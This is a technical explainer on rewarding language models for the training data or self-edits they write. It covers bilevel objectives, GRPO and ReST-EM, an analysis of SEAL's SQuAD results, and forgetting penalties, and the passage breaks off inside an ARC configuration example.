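# Reward design for models that generate their own training data or fine-tuning edits

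## Rewarding a model for the training data it writes

Synthetic training data is text that one model writes and another model learns from. Developers mostly control its quality by hand. They write a prompt, collect the output, throw away what looks poor and train a model on the rest. A smaller line of research trains the writing model with reinforcement learning, and computes the reward from how the data affects the model that learns from it.

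The *generator* is a model that writes training data, such as practice problems or a list of facts from an encyclopedia article. A second model, the *student*, trains on this data and then attempts the *downstream task*, such as a test of ten questions with known answers. The student's result becomes the generator's reward, and reinforcement learning makes the generator more likely to write similar data when the result is good. The student's training is called the *inner loop* and the generator's training the *outer loop*. Both models can start as copies of one model. For example, in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) train a language model to write *self-edits*, which consist of data, training settings or both, and the model then uses them to update its own weights.

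### How this differs from rewarding answers or filtering text

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards correct answers. The model attempts a maths problem, and a *verifier* (a program or model that decides whether an answer is correct) compares its answer with a reference and gives a reward of 1 or 0. This check can be as simple as pattern matching. No such check exists for how well a practice problem teaches, which depends on what the student model can already do, the other texts in the training run, and settings such as the learning rate. Long-division drills may help one student a great deal and another not at all. The direct way to measure their value is to train the student on them and test whether it improves.

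Filtering takes less work because it judges only the text. A developer generates a large pool and keeps whatever a judge model rates as fluent, correct or suitably hard. *Efficient Embedding-based Synthetic Data Generation for Complex Reasoning Tasks* (2026) criticises earlier work on synthetic data for giving little or no attention to the particular model that will train on it. A filter can also take this student model into account, without anyone training a generator. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (Kessler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses the student's current state to guide which synthetic examples it trains on next. Across four reasoning datasets and four small models, this beat generating everything in advance for a fixed budget, and simple selection criteria tended to work best. However, the model that writes the data stays the same, so it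 doesn't get better at writing for the student.

There is some evidence that the data that looks best is not always the most useful for training. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, rewarded one generator for its student's measured progress and another, as a substitute, for writing moderately difficult questions. A judge model found fully correct solutions in 32.8% of the questions that had driven the first student's progress, against 55% for the second generator. Yet the first generator's questions produced better students. A strict correctness filter would have discarded about two thirds of this more useful set. The result may not carry over to students that are already learning steadily, because the researchers chose target problems that the base model had failed in all 128 attempts.

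### The two-level objective

Let $\pi_\phi$ be the generator with weights $\phi$, $D$ a dataset that it writes, $\theta$ the student's starting weights and $S$ the score on the downstream task. The aim is then

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{D \sim \pi_\phi}\big[\,S(\theta'(D))\,\big], \qquad \theta'(D) = \mathrm{Train}(\theta, D).$$

The objective is to choose the generator that maximises the expected score of a student trained on the generator's data. The score is an expectation because the generator samples its text and so writes a different dataset each time. Sundaram and colleagues use nearly this formula, as do Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*. The formula has two levels because one optimisation sits inside another. Evaluating the outer expression at a single $D$ requires a whole training run.

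Thrush and colleagues estimate that optimizing this objective directly could in principle take thousands of times more compute than ordinary reinforcement learning on a language model, because each reward requires a full run of training and testing. Even with a small student update, Zweiger and colleagues needed 30 to 45 seconds to score one self-edit.

The objective is also hard to differentiate, because text consists of discrete tokens that can't be varied continuously, and a count of correct answers changes in jumps. Researchers can treat the inner loop as a black box and use only the score it produces, or they can compute a *metagradient*, the derivative of the student's final performance with respect to something set before training, such as the weight of one training example.

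### The training methods involved

Supervised fine-tuning is the most common inner loop. It adjusts the student's weights so that the student assigns higher probability to each successive token of the generated text. This step doesn't check whether the text is true, so the student also learns any errors in it.

Low-rank adaptation reduces the memory that step needs. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the method, which freezes each original weight matrix $\theta_0$ and learns a correction $\theta_B\theta_A$, the product of two thin matrices, so that a layer computes $\theta_0 x + \theta_B\theta_A x$. On GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the GPU memory by a factor of three. In the usual recipe, as *BaLoRA* (2026) describes it, $\theta_B$ starts at zero, so the correction has no effect at first, and after training one can add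 the product into the original weights. Deleting the product instead restores the student for the next candidate dataset.

Policy-gradient methods usually drive the outer loop. They sample outputs from a model, score them and shift the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. For $M$ sampled datasets with rewards $r_j$, the basic estimate of the gradient is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r_j \,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(D_j).$$

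The formula requires a number for each dataset but not the derivative of the process that produced that number, so calculating the reward can include an entire student training run.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a popular variant from the DeepSeekMath project. It samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and, as *Every Step Counts* (2026) sets out, replaces each raw reward with an *advantage*:

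$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

GRPO makes outputs that score above their group's mean more probable and those below it less probable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this removes the need for a separate value function, which would be another copy of the model, but that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than other methods. Avoiding the value function is not worth the extra samples when each one requires training a student. Small groups are also a problem, because the quality of the estimate depends on the group's size and on how much its rewards vary, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. If every candidate dataset leaves the student with the same score, all the advantages are zero and the generator learns nothing from the group.

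Test-time training is a short, usually temporary weight update for one task, made just before the model attempts it. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024), the user builds a small dataset from the test input, updates the weights on it and predicts with the updated weights. *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (2025) does the same with examples the model writes itself, using LoRA for the update. Many inner loops work this way, and Zweiger and colleagues describe theirs as a round of test-time training.

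### Earlier work

The idea is older than its use with large language models. Around 2015 to 2018, machine teaching researchers looked for the smallest training set that would lead a learner to a known target model, and curriculum learning ordered examples from easy to hard, mostly by hand-made rules. *Learning to Teach* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2018) replaced these rules with a teacher network trained by policy gradient. The teacher decided which existing examples in each batch the student would train on, but did not write any itself. Its reward was $-\log(t_\tau/T')$, where $t_\tau$ is the first batch at which the student's accuracy on held-out data passes a threshold and $T'$ is the maximum number of batches. The reward is about 0.69 if the student passes the threshold after half the maximum number of batches, and 2.3 if it does so after a tenth.

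*Generative Teaching Networks* (Such, Rawal and colleagues, 2019) trained a generator to turn random noise and a class label into an image for a student model to learn from. A freshly initialised student trained on these images for a few dozen steps. The researchers then measured its loss on real images and propagated the gradient back through every step of the student's training into the generator. This was possible because pixels, unlike text tokens, vary continuously. Maclaurin and colleagues had already used this method in 2015 to learn ten training images, but they adjusted the pixels directly instead of training a network to produce them. *Generative Teaching Networks* also used a new student in each outer-loop round so that the data would not suit just one set of starting weights.

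Students trained for 32 steps on generated handwritten digits were more accurate than students trained for 32 steps on real ones. The generated digits were often recognisable but did not look realistic. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the generated images were unrecognisable, but students still learned well from them. By contrast, a generative adversarial network, the best-known image generator of the time, is rewarded in training for images that resemble real data. Such and colleagues wanted a quick way to screen network designs, and did not expect their images to beat unlimited training on real ones. For the more promising half of the designs, a brief training run on generated images predicted the eventual ranking slightly better than three passes through the real data (rank correlations of 0.56 and 0.52), with about a ninth of the computation.

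Later work extended this idea. In *Towards Interactive Language Modeling* (2021), a policy gradient trains a teacher to select sentences for a student language model. *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) points out that training the teacher takes a lot of computation, because each of the teacher's episodes is an entire training run for the student. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (Ferreira, 2025) uses learned generators as stand-ins for the environments in which reinforcement-learning agents train.

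### Absolute score, gain and rank

Suppose a student model answers 3 of 10 questions about a chapter correctly. The generator writes two study sheets, A and B, and a fresh copy of the student trains on each. The copy trained on A answers 6 questions correctly, while the copy trained on B still answers 3.

There are three obvious ways to turn these results into rewards. The first is the absolute score, which is 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. The second is the gain over the starting score, which is 0.3 for A and 0 for B. The third is rank, which might give 1 to the best sheet in the group and 0 to the rest. All three favour A, but only the absolute score rewards B, even though B did not improve the model's score.

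The disagreement gets worse with a second chapter, on which the same student starts at 8 out of 10. The score stays at 8 after sheet C but falls to 7 after sheet D.

| Sheet | Before | After | Absolute score | Gain | Rank reward within its chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 8 | 7 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0 |

A developer who pools the four sheets and keeps the two with the highest absolute scores keeps C, which is useless, and D, which is harmful. Keeping the highest-scoring sheet from each chapter selects A and C. Only requiring a positive gain selects A alone.

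How much this matters depends on the outer loop. The starting score is the same whichever sheet the generator writes, so subtracting it leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, although it can reduce the noise. Under GRPO the starting score cancels entirely, because GRPO subtracts the group mean. A and B lie 0.15 above and below their mean whether the reward is the score or the gain, and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1. The rank reward gives the same advantages. C and D also get +1 and −1, so with two candidates per group, GRPO pushes the generator towards the useless sheet C as hard as towards A, even when the reward is the gain.

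In larger groups, the forms of reward again have different effects. If three sheets lead to 6, 5 and 3 correct answers, the middle one is above the mean score, so it becomes more probable under a reward for either absolute scores or gains. If only the best sheet is rewarded, the middle one becomes less probable. Rank rewards are also the most sensitive to chance, because when two sheets are equally good, one will often score a question higher and receive the whole reward. Sundaram and colleagues, who reward the gain, average each dataset's reward over several parallel student runs to reduce this kind of noise.

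### Four design choices

The reward usually measures the student's accuracy after training, but Fan and colleagues measured speed, and Thrush and colleagues allow any differentiable property of the student, including properties of its weights. The choice of measure affects what the generator learns. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) studies a related case, in which a model tutors a student in conversation without changing the student's weights. It finds that a reward for learning gains may favour teaching or merely telling, depending on how one measures learning. If the test repeats the question under discussion, stating the answer is enough to earn the reward. A reward for study sheets has the same weakness, since a sheet that lists the ten answers would probably score very high.

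The choice of test examples matters as much as the metric. The examples can come from the same passage as the training data, from a broader set of problems or from a single problem, and they must usually be *labelled pairs*, inputs with known correct outputs. Sundaram and colleagues never show the generator the hard problems used to compute its reward, and they reserve half of the hard problems for the final evaluation. This guards against copying, but the method still needs labelled pairs, which may be scarce in the subjects where synthetic data would help most.

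A reward for the whole dataset gives every line the same credit, whether or not it helped. If sheet A has twenty lines and the student answers three more questions correctly, two of those lines may account for the entire gain. The generator therefore needs many datasets to average out the credit given to lines that didn't help. Thrush and colleagues instead reward each text separately, which provides far more information per training run but requires a differentiable metric.

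Finally, a designer can measure the student's improvement by training a student for every candidate, or estimate it with a *proxy reward*, a score that takes less compute and should track that improvement. *Optimsyn* (2026) uses *influence*, an estimate of how much giving one training example more weight would change the student's performance, and reports that influence scores predict accuracy after fine-tuning. *Ask to Distill* (2026) scores a question by running a frozen student and a frozen teacher on the same response, which requires neither a reference answer nor a training run for each candidate. Estimates take much less compute, but the generator will learn to write whatever raises the estimate, and the estimate may stop tracking real improvement once the generator's output moves away from the data used to check it.

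These choices constrain each other. Measuring the contribution of every question in a set of 64 by leaving each one out in turn would take 64 extra training runs for a single dataset, and more to average out noise. Researchers therefore nearly always estimate the separate reward for each text.

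## Self-edits rewarded by questions about a passage

Zweiger and colleagues call their framework SEAL (self-adapting language models). In the main experiment, a language model reads an encyclopedia passage and writes a list of its implications. A copy of the model trains on the list and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The answers determine which lists the model learns to imitate.

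The passages come from SQuAD, a Stanford collection of Wikipedia paragraphs with human-written questions about them. Each answer is a phrase from the paragraph, such as a name or a date. The researchers picked SQuAD because it is fairly simple. Qwen2.5-7B, the 7-billion-parameter model they train, can understand the paragraphs when they are in its prompt, but without them it answers only about a third of the questions correctly. A clearly higher score after training means the training stored some of the paragraph's information in the model's weights.

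### The algorithm line by line

SEAL's pseudocode has nine lines:

1. Take a language model with weights $\theta$ and a dataset of pairs $(C, \tau)$. Here $C$ is a passage and $\tau$ is a set of questions about it with reference answers.
2. Begin step $t$ of the outer loop.
3. Draw a pair $(C, \tau)$ from the dataset.
4. Show the model $C$, but not $\tau$, and sample a self-edit SE.
5. Run the inner loop: fine-tune a copy of the model on SE, which turns $\theta_t$ into $\theta'_t$.
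6. Have the fine-tuned copy answer the questions in $\tau$ without access to $C$.
7. Compare its answers with the reference answers and compute a reward $r$.
8. Use $r$ and SE to update the original weights $\theta_t$ by reinforcement learning, which gives $\theta_{t+1}$.
9. Go back to line 2.

Line 8 starts from $\theta_t$, not $\theta'_t$, so the outer loop discards whatever the copy learned about the passage. Only a changed tendency to write some kinds of list rather than others carries over to the next step. The researchers test that tendency on passages not used in training.

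In its general form the reward is binary:

$$r(\mathrm{SE}, \tau, \theta_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if training on SE improves the model's performance on } \tau,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Because generator and student share their weights, the expected reward depends on $\theta$ in two ways. The weights determine which edits the model writes, and they also determine how much a student that starts from them gains from a given edit. Differentiating the expected reward gives one term for each:

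$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\mathrm{SE}\mid C)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, r(\mathrm{SE},\tau,\theta)\big].$$

The left-hand term makes successful edits more probable. The right-hand term, a metagradient, would move the weights to a place from which the same edit teaches more. A yes-or-no reward has no useful derivative, so Zweiger and colleagues drop this term by treating the reward as a constant. That leaves the basic policy-gradient estimate, averaged over $N$ passages with $M$ edits each:

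$$\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r_{ij}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\mathrm{SE}_{ij}\mid C_i).$$

Edits with $r_{ij}=0$ drop out of this sum, and each edit with $r_{ij}=1$ contributes exactly the gradient of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on that edit. So a developer can follow the policy gradient by sampling edits, discarding those with zero reward and fine-tuning on the rest. This is strictly true only for the first gradient step, because after it the weights are no longer the ones that produced the samples.

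### Stale rewards and the choice of ReST-EM

The reward for a self-edit can go out of date as the model changes. Suppose an edit about a bridge once raised the model from two correct answers out of five to four, earning a reward of 1. Some updates later, the model already answers four of the questions before any fine-tuning, and the same edit adds nothing. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, a correct answer stays correct however much the model changes, so a developer can reuse old samples by reweighting them for how likely the current model is to produce them. Reweighting doesn't help with old self-edits, because the reward itself has changed.

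In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the pair $(C, \theta)$, but the model observes only $C$ because its seven billion weights cannot fit in a prompt. Zweiger and colleagues therefore work on-policy: they sample every edit from the current model and compute its reward by fine-tuning that same model. The second requirement takes more compute because it prevents them from storing scored edits and training on them repeatedly.

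They first tried GRPO and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the model. Training was unstable with both, and they don't explain why. Noisy rewards are one plausible cause. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so when the rewards for a handful of edits differ only by chance, it turns small random differences into full-sized updates.

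They settled on ReST-EM, a simpler method that alternates between two steps. In the expectation step, the current model writes candidate edits and the inner loop scores them. In the maximisation step, supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the edits with a positive reward. The weights stay fixed throughout the expectation step, so all the edits in a round are scored on the same model. ReST-EM also never directly trains the model against an edit, so an edit that scores poorly by chance is only left out of the fine-tuning data.

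Imitating a small set of winners reduces the variety of what the model writes. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, saw this when they trained a model to list which of its own layers to update for each passage. Under the harshest setting of ReST, the model wrote only 14 different lists for 100 passages and gave the same list 61% of the time. Two milder settings produced 59 and 67 different lists, close to what the researchers got from the preference-based method they chose instead. Some tuning can therefore prevent the collapse, at least for short strings of numbers.

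### Two rounds of fifty passages

The knowledge experiment consists of two rounds of ReST-EM. In each round, the researchers take 50 SQuAD passages and sample five self-edits for each. They prompt the model to "produce a list of implications derived directly or indirectly from the content." They split each list at its line breaks into separate training documents and add the original passage. The inner loop then trains a LoRA adapter on these documents for ten epochs with a batch size of one.

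They repeat this with three random seeds for each edit, average the scores, and keep the edit with the highest average for each passage. The maximisation step fine-tunes the model on these 50 edits for two epochs in batches of ten, or about ten gradient steps. The whole reinforcement learning run consists of about twenty gradient steps on 100 examples.

Zweiger and colleagues mention in a footnote that the knowledge experiment does not use the binary reward in the formula, but instead rewards only the edit with the greatest improvement out of five. Because this reward depends on rank, it can reinforce an edit that makes the student worse. Suppose that the untouched model answers 60% of a passage's questions correctly, and that students trained on the five edits reach 33%, 40%, 47%, 47% and 53%. The binary formula would give every edit 0, since all five did harm. The selection step still keeps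 the edit that produced the 53% student, and the model learns to write more like it.

How often this happens is unclear. Even untrained edits raise accuracy by about seven points on average, so the best of five probably helps on most passages. Ranking also has an advantage over a binary reward. If most edits help a little, a binary reward would approve nearly all of them, and the model would learn little about which are better. A developer could get both benefits by first requiring a positive gain and then ranking the edits that pass, but this would require measuring the starting score of each passage.

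Chance is a more serious problem. A passage has about five questions, so three seeds give about 15 graded answers per edit. If each answer has a 45% chance of being correct, luck alone can give an edit's average score a standard deviation of up to 13 points. With that much noise, the highest-scoring of five equally good edits would score about 15 points too high. Many of the 100 selected edits may therefore have been no better than the rejected ones, although the selection can't be all luck, because the trained model writes better edits for new passages.

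The labels are SQuAD's question-answer pairs, about 250 in each round. The student answers in its own words, and string comparison would reject many correct answers, so the researchers use GPT-4.1, a much larger model from OpenAI, as a grader. It sees the question, the reference answer and the student's answer, and replies yes or no. Each round takes about 3,750 judgements. After training, the generator can write edits for a new passage without any questions. To train on passages that have no questions, Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own test questions while the passage is still in its prompt.

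Scoring 50 passages with five edits each and three seeds per edit takes 750 inner-loop fine-tuning runs a round, or about six hours on two H100 GPUs. Each example that reaches the maximisation step therefore requires 15 runs and about 14 minutes of GPU time, most of which goes to scoring edits that the researchers then discard.

### Accuracy with one passage and with 200

The test uses 200 further passages with 974 questions. In the single-passage setting, the model trains on one passage, answers the questions about that passage, and returns to its starting weights before the next. In the 200-passage setting, it writes five self-edits for every passage, trains on all of them in one run, and then answers all 974 questions.

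| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and self-edits before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's self-edits | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The 200-passage figures come from the first version of the paper (June 2025). They may differ in the later version, which VentureBeat covered in *Self-improving language models are becoming reality with MIT's updated SEAL*.

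Training on the passage alone barely helps, even with tuned settings, but adding the model's own implications helps a good deal before any reinforcement learning. *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, a news article from the researchers' department, MIT EECS, reports an improvement of nearly 15 percent in question answering. That matches the 14.3 percentage points between the base model and SEAL. Only 7.3 of those points come from the outer reinforcement learning loop, and the other 7.0 come from training on the passage with implications the model wrote before that loop.

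Zweiger and colleagues emphasise that SEAL's data outperforms GPT-4.1's despite coming from a much smaller model. The lead in the single-passage setting is 0.7 points, or about seven questions. If we treat the 974 questions as independent, the standard error of an accuracy near 47% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.47 \times 0.53}{974}} \approx 0.016,$$

so each figure carries a 95% margin of about 3.1 points. The difference between two such figures has a margin of about 4.4 points. Both students answered the same questions, which reduces the noise in the comparison. Yet even if they disagreed on only one question in ten, the margin would be about two points. On the other hand, the five or so questions about one passage all depend on the same edit and the same fine-tuned student, so 974 questions carry less information than 974 independent trials.

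A lead of 0.7 points is therefore well within the noise. The result supports only the claim that, after fine-tuning on 100 of its own best lists, a 7-billion-parameter model writes training data about as useful to itself as GPT-4.1's. It is little evidence of how good GPT-4.1's data could be, because GPT-4.1 received the plain implications prompt and no feedback from the student. The 7.3-point gain over untrained self-edits is much more secure, at about 71 questions and more than three standard errors. However, it comes from a single run of the outer loop, and another run might give a larger or smaller gain.

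In the 200-passage setting, SEAL leads GPT-4.1 by 4.4 points, which is about the margin of error for independent samples. Its lead over untrained self-edits shrinks to 2.8 points, a gap that chance could explain. Zweiger and colleagues describe the ranking of the methods as similar in the two settings, but here the untrained self-edits overtake GPT-4.1's data, whose score falls by almost seven points. Reinforcement learning may help less in this setting partly because five untrained edits per passage already cover most of the facts that a single edit leaves out.

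It is still encouraging that SEAL performs best here, because the reward never measured this setting. The generator's reward came from students that each trained on one list about one passage, but its lists remained useful when one student trained on a thousand of them at once.

### What the reward taught the model to write

Over the two rounds, the self-edits tend to become longer and more detailed. In the example Zweiger and colleagues give, a list of a few general implications becomes a longer list of specific facts. They describe the learned style as breaking the passage into "easily learnable atomic facts", each stating one piece of information. They add that the change is sometimes subtler.

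This style suits the test. Each SQuAD question is about one detail stated in the passage, and the generator has no information about which details will be tested, so covering as many as possible is a sensible strategy. An inference that connects two parts of the passage is rewarded only if a question depends on it. The reward also doesn't penalise a false statement that doesn't change the answers to the five questions. With essay questions or multi-step problems instead, the same algorithm might well train the model to write quite different lists.

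The inner loop gives longer lists a further advantage. Each line is a separate document, the batch size is one and the number of epochs is fixed at ten, so a list of 10 lines produces about 100 gradient steps and a list of 30 lines about 300. A longer list therefore states more facts and trains the student for longer, and the reward penalizes neither. In the MIT EECS article, Zweiger hopes that the model will learn to write study sheets with the right length and diversity of information. The reward has no term for either property, so the model will learn them only to the extent that they raise the score.

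If reinforcement learning mostly makes the lists longer, a developer could get much of the benefit by asking for a longer list. Zweiger and colleagues tested this by running two rounds of ReST-EM from each of five prompts. The accuracies below are for the single-passage setting.

| Prompt | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 | Total gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of implications | 39.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% | 7.3 |
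| Long list of implications | 49.3% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 2.5 |
| Very long list of implications | 45.0% | 51.5% | 52.1% | 7.1 |
| Rewrite in a few different ways | 49.4% | 55.3% | 55.6% | 6.2 |
| Questions and answers | 37.3% | 42.8% | 48.7% | 11.4 |

Inserting the word "long" into the prompt raised accuracy by 9.6 points, compared with 7.3 points from two rounds of reinforcement learning on the original prompt, with 1,500 inner loops. The untrained long prompt scored 49.3% and the trained original prompt 47.0%, although that gap is small enough to be chance. Untrained rewriting did as well as the untrained long prompt. These results make the comparison with GPT-4.1 look less impressive, because GPT-4.1's data would very likely also improve with a better prompt.

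Zweiger and colleagues write that reinforcement learning improved performance by roughly 6 to 11 points in all cases, but their own figures for the long prompt show a gain of only 2.5 points after two rounds, or 3.1 at the peak after round 1. Neither gain is clearly distinguishable from zero. One would also expect this pattern if the outer loop had mainly taught the model to write more.

Length can't explain all of the gains, however. Before training, the very long prompt did worse than the long one, so more text is not always better. Reinforcement learning still added 7.1 points to the very long prompt's score. Rewriting started with a high score and gained 6.2 points. In these two cases, the outer loop probably taught the model something about content or form, such as which details to include or how to avoid padding. The experiment can't confirm this because it doesn't hold the amount of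 text constant. A better comparison would give trained and untrained generators the same number of tokens and their students the same number of gradient steps.

The choice of prompt still matters after training. The five prompts end up between 47.0% and 55.6%, a spread larger than the gain from reinforcement learning for four of the five. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports an even worse starting point, taken from SEAL's published result files. Accuracy was 13.8% for a format in which the model saw the passage but no instruction, so training on what it wrote left the student far below the base model. The outer loop improves on a format that a person has chosen, and that choice may already account for most of the difference between good and bad data.

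Cheong and colleagues also reran SEAL's prompts for four rounds with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Accuracy with the implications prompt rose from 20.3% to 27.4% on the 200 test passages, a gain close to the original one. With the rewriting prompt, accuracy fell from 50.3% to 40.7%. The 95% margins are about three points, so the fall is hard to explain by chance. Accuracy also fell from 49.6% to 43.3% on the 50 training passages that supplied the rewards, so overfitting to those passages can't be the reason.

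Length again correlated with accuracy. The lists of implications grew longer over the rounds, while the rewrites became shorter. Cheong and colleagues suggest that a long rewrite has more chances to distort a fact, so selection favours short, safe rewrites, and over several rounds the model learns to leave information out. This fits the data, but they didn't test it directly. Another possibility is that repeated fine-tuning damaged the model as a student, since the generator and student share weights.

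Their setup differs from SEAL's in several ways at once. They left the original passage out of the student's training data, kept the best two edits instead of one, sampled 15 edits per passage instead of five, and used a different grader. Their model, Qwen3-8B, had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, unlike SEAL's base model. The missing passage may be the most important change. In SEAL, a rewrite that omits a date does limited damage because the student also trains on the passage that contains it. Without the passage, anything the generator leaves out is missing from the student's training data. At the least, the rerun shows that several rounds of keeping the best edits can make the average edit worse.

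### Forgetting over successive edits

The single-passage test restores the starting weights after every passage. A model that used self-edits to learn in practice would have to keep each update and add the next one to it. Zweiger and colleagues tried this with a stream of eight passages, testing the model on all earlier passages after each update. Accuracy on the earlier passages declined gradually as the edits accumulated but did not collapse. This is *catastrophic forgetting*, a neural network's tendency to lose old knowledge when it trains on something new.

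SEAL's reward comes only from questions about the current passage, so an edit that teaches this passage well but damages the model's other knowledge scores as highly as a harmless one. Zweiger and colleagues propose adding a penalty to the reward for regressions on earlier tasks. They also mention methods that restrict the weight update itself, for example to directions that should leave existing knowledge intact, but they tested neither approach.

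Wang and colleagues did test a penalty, in the experiment on choosing layers. For passage $t$ in a stream, their reward is

$$r = \mathrm{Acc}_t - \frac{\lambda}{t-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\big(b_s - \mathrm{Acc}_s\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_t$ is the updated model's accuracy on the questions about the new passage, $\mathrm{Acc}_s$ is its accuracy on those about an earlier passage $s$, and $b_s$ is the accuracy it had on passage $s$ just after learning it. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose that one candidate update answers 80% of the new questions but costs 30 points on the average earlier passage, and another answers 60% at no cost. With $\lambda = 1$ the rewards are 0.5 and 0.6, so the harmless update wins. Without the penalty, the destructive one would.

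Their model, an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, selects up to ten of its 28 layers, and the inner loop updates only those. The training data comes from a frozen model already trained with SEAL, which writes one list of implications per passage. Every method trains on the same lists. For each of 50 passages in a round, the researchers try ten selections of layers, keep the update with the highest reward and continue from the new weights. After two rounds, they test the model on a fresh stream of 100 passages.

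| Method | Accuracy just after each update | Accuracy on earlier passages at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| SEAL's procedure, applied passage after passage | 13.7% | 1.3% |
| Learned choice of layers, no penalty ($\lambda = 0$) | 34.3% | 14.6% |
| Learned choice of layers, with penalty ($\lambda = 1$) | 35.4% | 20.5% |
| Always the last ten layers | 28.8% | 20.1% |

The penalty raised final accuracy on the earlier passages by 5.8 points without reducing accuracy just after each update. With three seeds for the inner training, the gain is nearly three standard errors. Under SEAL's procedure, almost nothing was left after 100 edits, which suggests that the gentle decline over eight edits would have continued with more edits.

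The penalty's success looks smaller beside two other rows of the table. Always updating the last ten layers preserved almost as much knowledge as the penalty did, without training the generator, although the model then learned less from each new passage. A model that had never been updated would have answered 28.2% of the questions about the earlier passages correctly, against 20.5% for the model with the penalty, so by the end of the stream the 100 updates had removed more knowledge of these passages than they had added.

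This may be partly because the penalty averages over the earlier passages, so with $\lambda = 1$ the new passage counts as much as all the old ones combined. At passage 100, an update that gains 20 points on the new passage and loses 10 on each of the 99 others still earns a higher reward than one that changes nothing. To protect the total amount of knowledge, the penalty would have to grow with the length of the stream. Wang and colleagues suggest adjusting $\lambda$ to the context length in future work.

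The penalty also requires a lot of computation. The reward now depends on the questions from every earlier passage, and each candidate has to answer all of them. With about five questions per passage, one round of 50 passages and ten candidates requires about 2,500 answers to new questions and 61,000 to old ones. For streams without questions, Wang and colleagues replace accuracy with the probability that the model assigns to the new and old texts. This removes the need for labels, but each candidate must still reprocess the old texts.

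The model in this experiment only chooses layers, so it is still unknown whether a penalty could teach a generator to write data that causes less forgetting, for example by restating related older facts next to the new ones. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar idea without a reward. Its model writes questions and answers about what it already knows and trains on them alongside the new task. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter model, choosing these questions with knowledge of the incoming task preserved 2.75 percentage points more of the initially correct answers than choosing them at random. This measure is also useful because it counts how many initially correct answers remain correct after the update, whereas in Wang and colleagues' formula a gain on one old passage can offset a loss on another.

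The source of the training text may also affect forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Llama and Qwen models. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting for the same or better performance on the new task, and the researchers traced the difference to its use of text the model had just produced. They found that approximately on-policy text may be enough to reduce forgetting. Self-edits are only partly on-policy, because the model writes them with the passage in its prompt, but the student trains on them without the passage, when the same model would have been much less likely to produce them. They are still probably closer to Qwen's usual output than GPT-4.1's lists are. This might help explain why GPT-4.1's data lost so much of its value when the student trained on 200 passages together, though nobody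 has tested it.

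## Self-edits that choose augmentations, training settings and templates

In the SQuAD experiments, Zweiger and colleagues fixed the prompt, the learning rate and the number of epochs, and the model wrote only the training text. In another experiment, the model chose from a list of ways to augment existing examples and set a few training options. A program then built the dataset from those choices, without the model writing any training text.

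### A self-edit for an ARC puzzle

The puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each one shows two to seven *demonstrations*, which are pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by filling each closed shape with red. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right.

The model is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 1-billion-parameter model from Meta with no special training on ARC. It gets a round of test-time training on each puzzle, using the method from *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. If a puzzle has three demonstrations, a program can make a practice puzzle with a known answer by hiding the output of one and leaving the other two as examples. Hiding a different output each time gives three practice puzzles. Flipping or rotating all the grids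 in a practice puzzle gives more, because the transformed grids still follow a consistent rule.

How the program builds this data matters a lot. In that paper's tests, a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on synthetic puzzles solved 5 of 80 ARC puzzles without test-time training and 29 with it. When test-time training left out the flips and other transformations, the model solved 13. The choice of which tokens count in the loss mattered less, as the model still solved 26 puzzles when the loss ignored the demonstrations' outputs.

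The researchers in that study used one hand-tuned configuration for every puzzle. SEAL's generator instead reads a puzzle's demonstrations and writes a configuration in JSON, a common text format for structured data. With illustrative values, one self-edit looks like this:

```json
{
  "data_generation": {
    "use_basic_augmentations": true,
    "use_size_augmentations": false,
    "use_chain_augmentations": true,
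    "use_repeat_augmentations": false
  },
  "training": {
    "strategy": "train_using_output_tokens",
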